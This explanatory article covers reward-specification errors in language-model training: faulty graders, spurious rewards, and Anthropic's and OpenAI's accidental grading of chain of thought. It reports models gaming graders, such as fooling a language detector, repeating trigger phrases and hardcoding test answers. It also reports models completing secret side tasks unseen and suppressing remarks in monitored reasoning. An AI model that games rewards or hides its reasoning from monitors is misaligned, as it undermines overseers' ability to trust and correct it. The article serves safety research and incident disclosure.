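False negatives are less dangerous because the model can usually learn to avoid them. In one extreme test, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both still improved at arithmetic. But when the grader instead rejected correct answers without the LaTeX marker, OLMo finished at 84.6 percent, compared with 93.5 percent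 under a correct grader.

#### Predicting which triggers do damage

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* explains the difference between trigger words with a quantity called the conditional advantage. Let *S*ₜ be the set of outputs that contain trigger *t*, and let *A*\* be an output's advantage under a correct grader. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

*C* is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers ran about 60 further experiments, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

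| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common trigger, "reason step by", left the model repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the model stopped using it as it learned to do the sums. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common during training, and accuracy levelled off.

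A grader's error rate at the start of training does not show these effects. A grader that accepts every output containing a rare phrase has a J close to 1 at first, but its false-positive rate climbs as the model uses the phrase more often. A grader can also do more harm when it accepts fewer wrong answers. When the researchers halved the range of the grader that accepted nearby answers, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, the results got worse, probably because this pushed the model towards consistently high or low estimates.

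The damage also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it, but it was more sensitive to numerical tolerances. Its accuracy levelled off at the smallest tolerance tested, one part in 10,000, and collapsed at all the others. Xin's three-stage checker uses that same smallest tolerance, so a setting that looks strict can still hold back training on decimal arithmetic.

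#### Triggers that work only some of the time

Models may not learn to exploit a fault that occurs unreliably. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the models did not learn to use it, and training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low, but conditional advantage is defined with a correct grader, so it doesn't depend on how often the fault occurs.

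Expected reward gives a better explanation. If an output with the trigger is always wrong, its average reward is 1 when the fault always fires and 0.5 when it fires half the time. In the second case, a model that gets 20 percent of sums right without the trigger would still gain from using it at first. Once the model gets more than half of them right, it receives more reward without the trigger. When the fault fires 80 percent of the time, the trigger keeps its advantage for longer. This fits what happened to Qwen, whose accuracy began to collapse, then started recovering after about 100 steps, though it did not reach the level of a normal run.

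Real graders have triggers too. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept responses that opened with a generic phrase. After training against it, 94 percent of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". Other real faults, such as the leaky test suites mentioned earlier, are harder to exploit.

Occasional use of a correct grader may not be enough to undo the damage from a faulty one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a correct grader at every tenth step largely rescued the runs that would otherwise have levelled off, but the "python" run still collapsed and needed the correct grader at every second step. In most of these runs, the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

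### When a wrong reward does no harm, or even helps

Some mistakes in a reward barely affect training, and a few speed it up, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). Their analysis uses a simplified policy that faces a single task, has a fixed list of possible outputs and follows exact gradients. In the simplest version, each output *y* has its own weight *z*, which changes at the rate

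$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where π(*y*) is the output's current probability, *r*(*y*) its reward and *r̄* the policy's average reward.

This equation implies that two kinds of reward error are harmless. If the average reward is 0 and the code gives a bad output −0.5 instead of −1, the output still becomes less likely. If the policy almost never produces an output, π(*y*) is close to zero, so a wrong reward for it hardly matters. This fits the model that never wrote "python". But Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare outputs weakens exponentially as training gets longer, so it is of little use for long runs.

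An error can help when a mediocre output is much more common than the best one. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 percent, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre output's weight grows at a rate of 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast as the best output's rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144. The policy settles on the mediocre output and can stay there for a very long time, because the best one has become so rare.

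Suppose a bug gives the mediocre output −1 as well. The average reward drops to −0.98 and only the best output is above it, so the policy moves straight towards that output. By the same reasoning, a bug that gives a common bad output a middling reward can do harm, because the policy can get stuck on that output even though the best one still earns more.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, by asking it to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. A single extra character could turn the first into the second, because `//` in Python divides and rounds down:

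```python
reward = followed / 2     # 0, 0.5 or 1
reward = followed // 2    # 0, 0 or 1
```

When one instruction started out much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In those cases, the typing mistake would have improved the result. In other cases where one instruction started out much easier, partial credit quickly taught the model both, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards generally worked.

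## What happened when reward code read reasoning it was meant to ignore?

Developers usually want the grader to ignore a model's chain of thought and score only the answer, or the actions the model took. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, some training code gave the grader the reasoning as well. The difference can be as small as one argument in a function call, as in this invented example:

```python
reward = grade(task, output.answer)       # intended
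reward = grade(task, output.full_text)    # includes the chain of thought
```

Unlike a reversed comparison, letting a grader see the reasoning by mistake can make it better at telling good outputs from bad ones, because the reasoning may reveal a trick that the answer hides. Suppose a model writes four programs for a coding task that all just return the values the tests expect, and it states this plan in its chain of thought for two of them. A language model grader that sees only the programs may miss the trick and give all four a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. If it also sees the reasoning, it gives 0 to the two outputs where the plan was stated. The average reward is then 0.5, so the advantages are −0.5 for those two outputs and +0.5 for the two where the plan was not stated.

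All four programs are the same, so training's effects on the program text roughly cancel, and the remaining effect is to discourage announcing the plan. An honest program would also have earned 1, so the reward favours honest work over open cheating but does not distinguish it from silent cheating.

Training still changes the reasoning when the grader can't see it. The update applies to everything the policy wrote, so habits of thought that lead to high-scoring answers become more common, and the reasoning can get shorter, as it sometimes did in Yan and Hewitt's experiment. Developers hide the reasoning only to keep the reward from depending on how it reads.

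### Why developers protect the chain of thought

Reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to find out why it did something. During a training run for what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, researchers used the older GPT-4o to look for reward hacking in coding tasks. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o did much better when given the chain of thought than when given only actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* points out that the reasoning can also show whether a model has identified a situation as a test and changed its behavior as a result.

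These uses depend on how the model was trained. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI explains that reading the chain of thought to probe a model's goals works only if training has put no pressure on what the model writes there. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several outside research groups, call the opportunity to monitor reasoning "new and fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, the things that could end this opportunity include accidental pressure on the reasoning, penalties for length, and new kinds of model that don't reason in text.

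### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic reported its largest known case in the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026. A technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8 percent of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score outputs by how much people would like them.

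The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it lasted through the training of at least three models. Anthropic gives the 8 percent figure only for Mythos Preview. In the passage that reports the error, Anthropic gives no cause beyond "a technical error" and doesn't explain how it found the error. It redacted part of that passage to protect intellectual property.

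Anthropic had already reported a smaller error of this kind. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, a separate fault exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process at that point. The larger error also affected Opus 4.6, but apparently no one had noticed it yet.

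Opus 4, an earlier model, also had its reasoning exposed to grading. Redwood Research attributes this to a lack of clarity about whether avoiding it was a priority for Anthropic at all. If nobody had decided to keep the reasoning out of the reward, the code didn't depart from a plan, so this wasn't a specification error in the sense used here.

#### Did the exposure change the models?

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason without writing the steps down and to keep a secret while working on a task.

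Its tests address this only indirectly. In one, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and its accuracy did not drop. That is good evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but a model that had only learned to leave things out of its reasoning would also pass.

Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures how often a model completes a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0 percent for earlier models to about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. The grading error could have contributed to the increase, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors. Opus 4.6, its immediate predecessor, was trained with the same error, so comparing the two can't isolate the error's effect.

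Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a model's internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts without writing anything about it. The same doubt applies to this finding, since training may have taught the model not to mention such suspicions, or it may never have needed to write them down.

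Two other influences on the reasoning came from deliberate training choices. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from previous models, and some of the filters used to select them could read the chain of thought. Those previous models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview could therefore have learned to leave such content out even if its reward code had been correct.

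### The charge of inadequate processes

Redwood Research estimates that someone at Anthropic could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours' work, by looking at samples of what the reward code received. It estimates that a process to catch most such errors before training would take about two person-weeks. It suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that the error occurred because many teams build training environments in parallel, any environment can expose the reasoning, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking them all.

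Anthropic checked environments before training for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, and it found and fixed numerous problems. But a reviewer who looked only for those two faults could have approved an environment that passed the grader too much text, because its instructions could still be clear and its reward hard to cheat.

The exposure would have been harmless wherever the reward code did not use the extra text. For example, a program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. Many of the office and computer tasks may have worked this way. The exposure is less likely to have been harmless with the preference models, because a model that scores a whole transcript can lower the score for a stated intention to cheat, even if its main job is to judge whether the task is complete.

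Redwood Research guesses in its post that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because of features of Anthropic's training other than these errors. One is that the models don't separate thinking from answering very sharply, so training on answers also shapes the thinking. Redwood also notes that Anthropic relies little on reading the chain of thought when it argues that its models are safe, and that the company is probably more careful with the checks it does rely on.

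In its update, Anthropic accepts much of the criticism of its processes. It lists errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the development of Mythos Preview, and concludes that they "reflect a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It also says the errors pose no significant safety risk at the model's current level of capability.

The problem persisted into the summer. According to Webull, an investor news feed, Anthropic estimated in its next risk report that the reasoning had leaked into reward calculations in 2.7 percent of episodes for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic treated this as a lower bound and announced controls meant to bring the share below 0.1 percent. The feed also describes a separate training-data bug that directly taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours, when the data should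 only have taught it to flag them. Anthropic caught that bug during training.

The blogger thezvi (2026), reviewing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour. The company had run an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The fault was in testing rather than training, but it too lasted because the software kept working and nobody was looking at the right records.

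### OpenAI's scan of its past training runs

In the post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed the same kind of mistake in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

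Redwood Research reports that OpenAI's graders were language models that scored transcripts, and that in some training runs the transcripts included the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this after building a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and running it on past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the trajectories (the complete records of the model's attempts). The system can also check new runs, and Redwood Research thinks it may permanently solve this particular problem at OpenAI.

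| Models | Exposed share | Figure reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the smaller error) | Under 0.01% of samples | Redwood Research |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% of episodes | Webull |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories | Redwood Research |

These figures measure how often the reasoning reached the reward code, not how often it changed a reward. They are also hard to compare, because anything in a transcript can influence a language model that reads it, while some of Anthropic's exposed reward code may have ignored the extra text.

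OpenAI gave three reasons to think the mistake probably did little harm. First, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. These agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions.

Second, OpenAI tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that in some of the tests behind this score, researchers change something in the model's environment and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call the metric g-mean². It is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90 percent of true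 cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Third, OpenAI ran a series of experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, to see how much pressure would change what a model writes. In all but one experiment, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any released model. The properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially.

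### What those tests could have missed

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer considers the evidence against serious damage to monitorability moderately strong, and judges that it removes about 80 percent of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about effects too small or too rare for these tests to detect.

The comparison of graders has limited precision. Two graders with different instructions might disagree 3 percent of the time for reasons unrelated to the chain of thought. If seeing the chain of thought changed 1 percent of the scores, that change could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary disagreement. The reviewer suggests a better measure, which is the average difference between the rewards from the two kinds of grader, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards during training.

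An effect of 1 percent could still matter because the training runs are so large. The reviewer guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking was trained on ten trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, since OpenAI treats the real figure as commercially sensitive. If the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of these tokens, and the reasoning determined 1 percent of its scores, then the reasoning would have determined the reward for 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer considers this plausibly more than in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability.

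The monitorability score has a different weakness, which the reviewer illustrates with a hypothetical case. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes only those trajectories. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The score would not change, because it comes from tests of other things. These trajectories would make up 1.5 in every 100,000 (the review gives ten times that, which appears to be a slip), so the pressure would be weaker than in the calculation above.

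It is unknown how quickly a model would learto drop such remarks. OpenAI's third set of experiments covered more common features of the reasoning, and the reviewer would like to see them repeated for rare admissions of bad intent. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough transcripts to know. The reviewer's subjective estimate is that there is about a 3 percent chance that training suppressed remarks of this kind.

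Such suppression would probably do limited practical harm for now. In the reviewer's view, a model that no longer mentions a bad goal in passing would probably still reveal what it was doing if it attempted something damaging. According to Redwood Research's post on Anthropic, pressure on the chain of thought mostly affects what a model writes when it doesn't need to, and does less to help it solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

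Findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, support this distinction. METR examined leading models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which makes monitoring likely to work. METR based this partly on the models' architecture, which rules out long chains of step-by-step thought without text, and partly on statements that the companies "did not intentionally train AI reasoning to look legible". Those statements could be true even if reasoning was graded by accident, so they are less reassuring than they seem.

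Misbehaviour that takes little thought is harder to rule out. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but objected that the model could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal. A grader that punished candid remarks would make such misbehaviour even harder to find, because those remarks might have been the only sign of it.

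The reviewer complained in the first version of the review that crucial information was missing, and OpenAI staff added answers to the most important questions before publication. The reviewer still found that the conclusion depends on how far one trusts the company. Readers who assume the unshared evidence is favourable will find the post very reasonable, but those who suspect OpenAI of selecting its evidence will not find it convincing at all.

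### What a run without the error could show

The most direct test would be to retrain the same model with only the grader's input corrected and compare the two versions. OpenAI's repeated run for GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5.4 Thinking, which presumably reasons at greater length. Without a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error, nobody can tell whether its greater skill at keeping secrets came from the error or from its general ability.

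One clean copy might not be enough, because two runs with identical code can differ by chance. To recognise a small effect, researchers would need several runs with the error and several without, which would be very expensive for a frontier model. They would also have to measure the right thing in enough transcripts. If a clean model would admit to a bad goal in one transcript out of a thousand, a sample of a thousand would have a 37 percent chance of containing no admission.

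OpenAI, like Anthropic, sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones. If an older model had already learned to leave certain things out of its reasoning, the clean copy and the faulty copy could both inherit that behavior, and comparing them would show no difference.

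## Why can training look healthy while the objective is wrong?

During training, developers mostly watch a chart of the average reward. A reversed sign looks different on that chart depending on whether the reversal happens before or after the code logs the reward.

The earlier policy with two possible answers starts out right 30 percent of the time. Ten correct training steps raise that to 80 percent, and ten reversed steps lower it to 9 percent. Here is what developers would see in each case.

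| Mistake | Share of right answers | Logged reward | Evaluation that reuses the training grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.80 |
| The grader reverses the reward before logging | 0.30 → 0.09 | 0.70 → 0.91 | 0.70 → 0.91 |
| The loss reverses the reward after logging | 0.30 → 0.09 | 0.30 → 0.09 | 0.30 → 0.09 |
| Only the log reverses the reward | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.80 |

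A reversed loss is fairly easy to notice because the reward falls from the first step. A reversed grader, which marks wrong answers as correct, is much harder to notice if the evaluation imports the same function. This can easily happen, since programmers try not to write the same code twice. The training reward and the evaluation score then rise together while the policy gets worse. The only oddity is that a model that gets 30 percent of its answers right starts with a score of 0.70.

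The loss curve doesn't help much in detecting a flipped sign in GRPO. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so the loss starts every update at about zero (apart from any KL penalty) whether or not its sign is flipped. The error is easier to spot in supervised learning because the usual loss, −log *p*, can never be negative, so a negative value in the training log means that something has flipped the sign.

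Even when every plus and minus sign in the code is correct, a high reward can be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for a model that answers questions by searching. The first gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. The second gave partial credit for shared words, and the third also gave at least 0.1 to any wrong answer in the right format. In one set of runs, the third reward reached the highest peak, 0.358, but its model had the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5 percent. The exact-match reward peaked at only 0.216, with 21.6 percent exact matches. These match rates are too close to rank the models, but they show that a higher reward under a different formula doesn't necessarily mean more right answers.

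### Benchmark gains from random rewards

Separate scoring code would expose the reversed grader in the table. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a score on an independent benchmark can also rise when the reward is useless. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a set of maths problems and varied only the rule for giving rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of the problems in MATH-500.

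| What earned the reward | Change in MATH-500 score, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

A coin toss has a J of 0, so on average it should teach the model nothing. If a bug had replaced the grader with a random number generator, a team that looked only at MATH-500 would have thought the run had succeeded. The reward chart would have been more informative here, because it would have stayed at about 0.5 throughout.

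The result of rewarding wrong answers is stranger, because the grader rejected every correct output. To build the wrong labels, Shao and colleagues sampled answers from the untrained model, took the most common one for each question, and kept only the questions where it was wrong. They suggest that many of these answers were close to the truth, so the labels still rewarded mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that the labels worked partly as a format reward, since the model had to produce an answer that the grader could read. Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong labels, described earlier, support the second explanation.

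Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, generally stayed flat or got worse under random and incorrect rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains shrank on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than the model's training data. Correct rewards worked clearly better there, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

#### What changed in the model

Part of the gain came from the model writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did this in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9 percent of the time when it wrote code and 28 percent of the time when it didn't. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the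 overall score to about 59 percent, which accounts for roughly half of the observed gain.

Changing the prompt produced much of the same improvement without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that an instruction unrelated to the task raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect how poorly the default prompt brought out what the model could do.

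Rewards can also matter little when no weights change. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when earlier attempts and their rewards were put in the prompt, reversing, randomising or removing the rewards barely changed the results.

### Three explanations for the gains

#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The code often uses one batch of outputs for several updates. With a typical setting, clipping stops the code from encouraging a token once its probability reaches 1.2 times what it was when the batch was generated. A token with a probability of 50 percent can therefore rise to 60 percent, but one at 1 percent only to 1.2 percent. Random encouragement and discouragement would otherwise cancel on average, but they argue that clipping tips the balance towards things the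 model already does often, such as writing Python.

They tested this by disabling clipping in three ways. The model then no longer improved reliably, though its performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, using the same model, the same training problems and similar settings. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

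The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so it partly cancels when the code adds up many responses, while a consistent bias accumulates. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise in each response would add up to about the same size as the accumulated noise after about 300 responses.

#### Contamination

A second explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the MATH-500 problems during pre-training, and that almost any further training helps them recall the answers. To test this, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculation problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random and incorrect rewards brought small, unstable gains at best.

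This fits the weaker gains on AIME 2025. But calculation exercises differ from competition problems in other ways, so the model may have had no rarely used habit that would help with them. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling answers alone.

#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already good at the task. If *n* of *G* outputs are right, a correct grader would give the right outputs a total advantage of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards remove exactly this much advantage on average. With 16 outputs, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and about 0.9 when 15 are right.

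But the loss equals the entire useful signal at every level of accuracy, so on average there is nothing left to learn from. The formula can explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but not why they improve.

Their experiments are more persuasive, though not conclusive. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps of training with random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve comparably. Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's base and its teacher both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so contamination could still explain the improvement. Shao and colleagues did see Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improve under random rewards, but more slowly than the 7B model.

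#### Where the dispute stands

The newest evidence comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used synthetic problems, so contamination is unlikely to explain all the gains. The paper compared two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of main pre-training and one from slightly later, after the developers had switched to more carefully selected data. Both copies then trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, so neither could benefit from having written better answers.

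| Who wrote the responses | Mean gain of the earlier copy | Mean gain of the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier copy | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| The later copy | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The later copy gained more in both cases, so response quality can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues call the missing factor reachability, meaning how far and how readily a given kind of training can improve a model from its current state. Reachability offers a way to measure the difference between the copies but doesn't explain what happens inside the model.

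The averages also hide large differences between runs. In the group with a mean gain of 4.5 points, one of the 16 runs rose from 13.5 to 80 percent, so the other 15 must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. Anyone who saw only the best run would badly overestimate the usual gain from random rewards.

No explanation yet accounts for all these results, and the two groups that switched off clipping still disagree about what happens without it. They agree that the improvement draws on something the model acquired before this stage of training.

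### When the reward and the real result diverge

An inflated training reward does not always mean that the model is learning the wrong thing. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a preregistered comparison, meaning that the researchers fixed their main test and its pass mark before collecting data. They trained a small coding model on the same 250 tasks with two different rewards, using five runs for each. One reward required a program to pass the original tests, about three per task, while the other instead required it to pass about 105 additional tests per task.

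After 400 steps, the copies trained with the original tests had a training reward 8.37 points higher than the other copies. On new problems, where all copies faced the additional tests, they scored 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points the researchers had set as the largest they would accept. Both groups had improved on the untrained model, so the difference wasn't small just because neither had learned anything.

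The leaks did not make wrong programs more common during training, but the models were small and the runs were short, so the result might not hold for larger models or longer training. In a later, exploratory analysis of new problems whose original tests were weak, the copies trained on the original tests were 1.60 points behind, but five problems accounted for 60 percent of that gap.

Verma reports a case in which accuracy did fall. A search agent earned reward for correct answers and for using words from the documents it had found. It lost reward for searching too often, repeating searches or making malformed tool calls. At step 500, it matched the reference answer on an average of 26.8 percent of held-out questions. At step 1,000, the training reward was about 0.50, but the match rate had fallen to 19.9 percent.

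The agent could earn the other rewards without answering correctly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an answer supported by the documents earns another 0.3. If accuracy falls by 6.9 percentage points, the average reward stays the same as long as the share of answers earning the 0.3 rises by 23 percentage points.

Verma's code added the terms as planned, so this was a badly chosen objective rather than a specification error. A mistyped weight could have produced the same two curves. The cause wasn't obvious at the time either. Training later collapsed at step 1,302, and Verma first suspected that answers were running into the length limit. Doubling the limit didn't help, and the collapse had returned by step 1,416. (Verma also dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but the recorded scores show that it had begun by step 1,000.)

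An agent can also improve while its reward stays flat. When Verma rewrote the description of the agent's search tool and continued training, held-out accuracy improved considerably while the training score barely moved.

### Which measurements can reveal a wrong objective?

A rising reward shows that the optimiser is increasing the number it receives, which it would do just as well if that number were wrong. An evaluation that uses the same grader as training adds little evidence. If held-out accuracy, measured with separate scoring code, keeps falling while the reward rises, then either the two are measuring different things or the model is learning something that doesn't carry over to new tasks. A rise in held-out accuracy is much less informative, because Qwen's accuracy rose even with random rewards.

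One way for developers to interpret a rise in score is to repeat the run with random rewards and compare the results. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was tested on MATH-500, training with correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with random rewards. Gains from different sources may not add up, so 7.7 is a rough estimate of what the correct answers contributed, but it is a better one than 29.1. A second full run may be affordable for a small model but not for a frontier one.

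Comparing the trained model with a well-prompted original model takes less compute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed several claims of this kind, argue that if reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original when the original's prompt includes a few worked examples.

The choice and number of test problems matter as well. The new calculation problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?* separated correct rewards from random ones far more clearly than MATH-500 did. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 examples changed when the test grew to 500. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and about 2 with 500.

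Accuracy also does not measure how the model reached its answers. Verma describes two agents with the same score, one of which searched for information while the other answered from memory. A specification error can likewise change a model's behaviour without making its answers less accurate. The reversed length penalty from the earlier example would do this, and developers would notice only if they tracked the number of lines separately.

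## Which tests reveal a wrong objective before training begins?

Developers can catch many specification errors in seconds, before training, by running the reward and update code on examples where they already know the right result. Knowing which mistakes are most common would help them decide what to test first, but researchers' collections of real faults in machine-learning programs mostly leave out slips such as a reversed comparison.

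### What studies of real faults found

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, examined 1,059 bug reports, fixes and questions from GitHub and Stack Overflow and interviewed 20 developers and researchers. They found 375 faults of 92 types. One category covers badly chosen or wrongly calculated loss functions. In a follow-up survey of 21 other people, 65 percent had come across such a fault, and most of them rated it major or critical.

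*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) narrowed 761 posts and issues to 27 faults of 11 types. None of the types is a wrong reward. Several concern the update, and 89 percent of the 19 people surveyed had encountered a wrong update rule. Three of the 19 raised problems with defining the task or its reward, but the researchers excluded these as not directly related to faults in programs.

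In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) started with 2,787 posts and identified 48 types of fault, eight of which concern the reward function. Most of the eight are poor design choices, such as giving reward too rarely, rather than code that fails to do what the programmer intended.

These numbers don't give a failure rate per training run, because nobody counted the runs without faults. All three studies also left out ordinary programming errors, such as a mistyped `<`. Before filtering their material, Humbatova and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 items from GitHub and found that 97 were not specific to deep learning.

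People also report only the faults they notice. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) surveyed 103 people about bugs that produce no error message, and one replied, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". The faults researchers find also depend on where they look. Humbatova and colleagues found wrong training labels once in their GitHub and Stack Overflow material, but 12 times in their interviews.

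### Testing the reward

#### Known good and bad outputs

The simplest test takes a few outputs written by hand and sends them through the same code that training will use. In Python, `assert` stops the program if a condition is false:

```python
good = "def double(x): return 2 * x"
bad  = "def double(x): return x + 2"

assert production_reward(task, good) == 1.0
assert production_reward(task, bad) == 0.0
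```

The bad program gives the right answer for 2, so it would pass a test suite that tested only that number.

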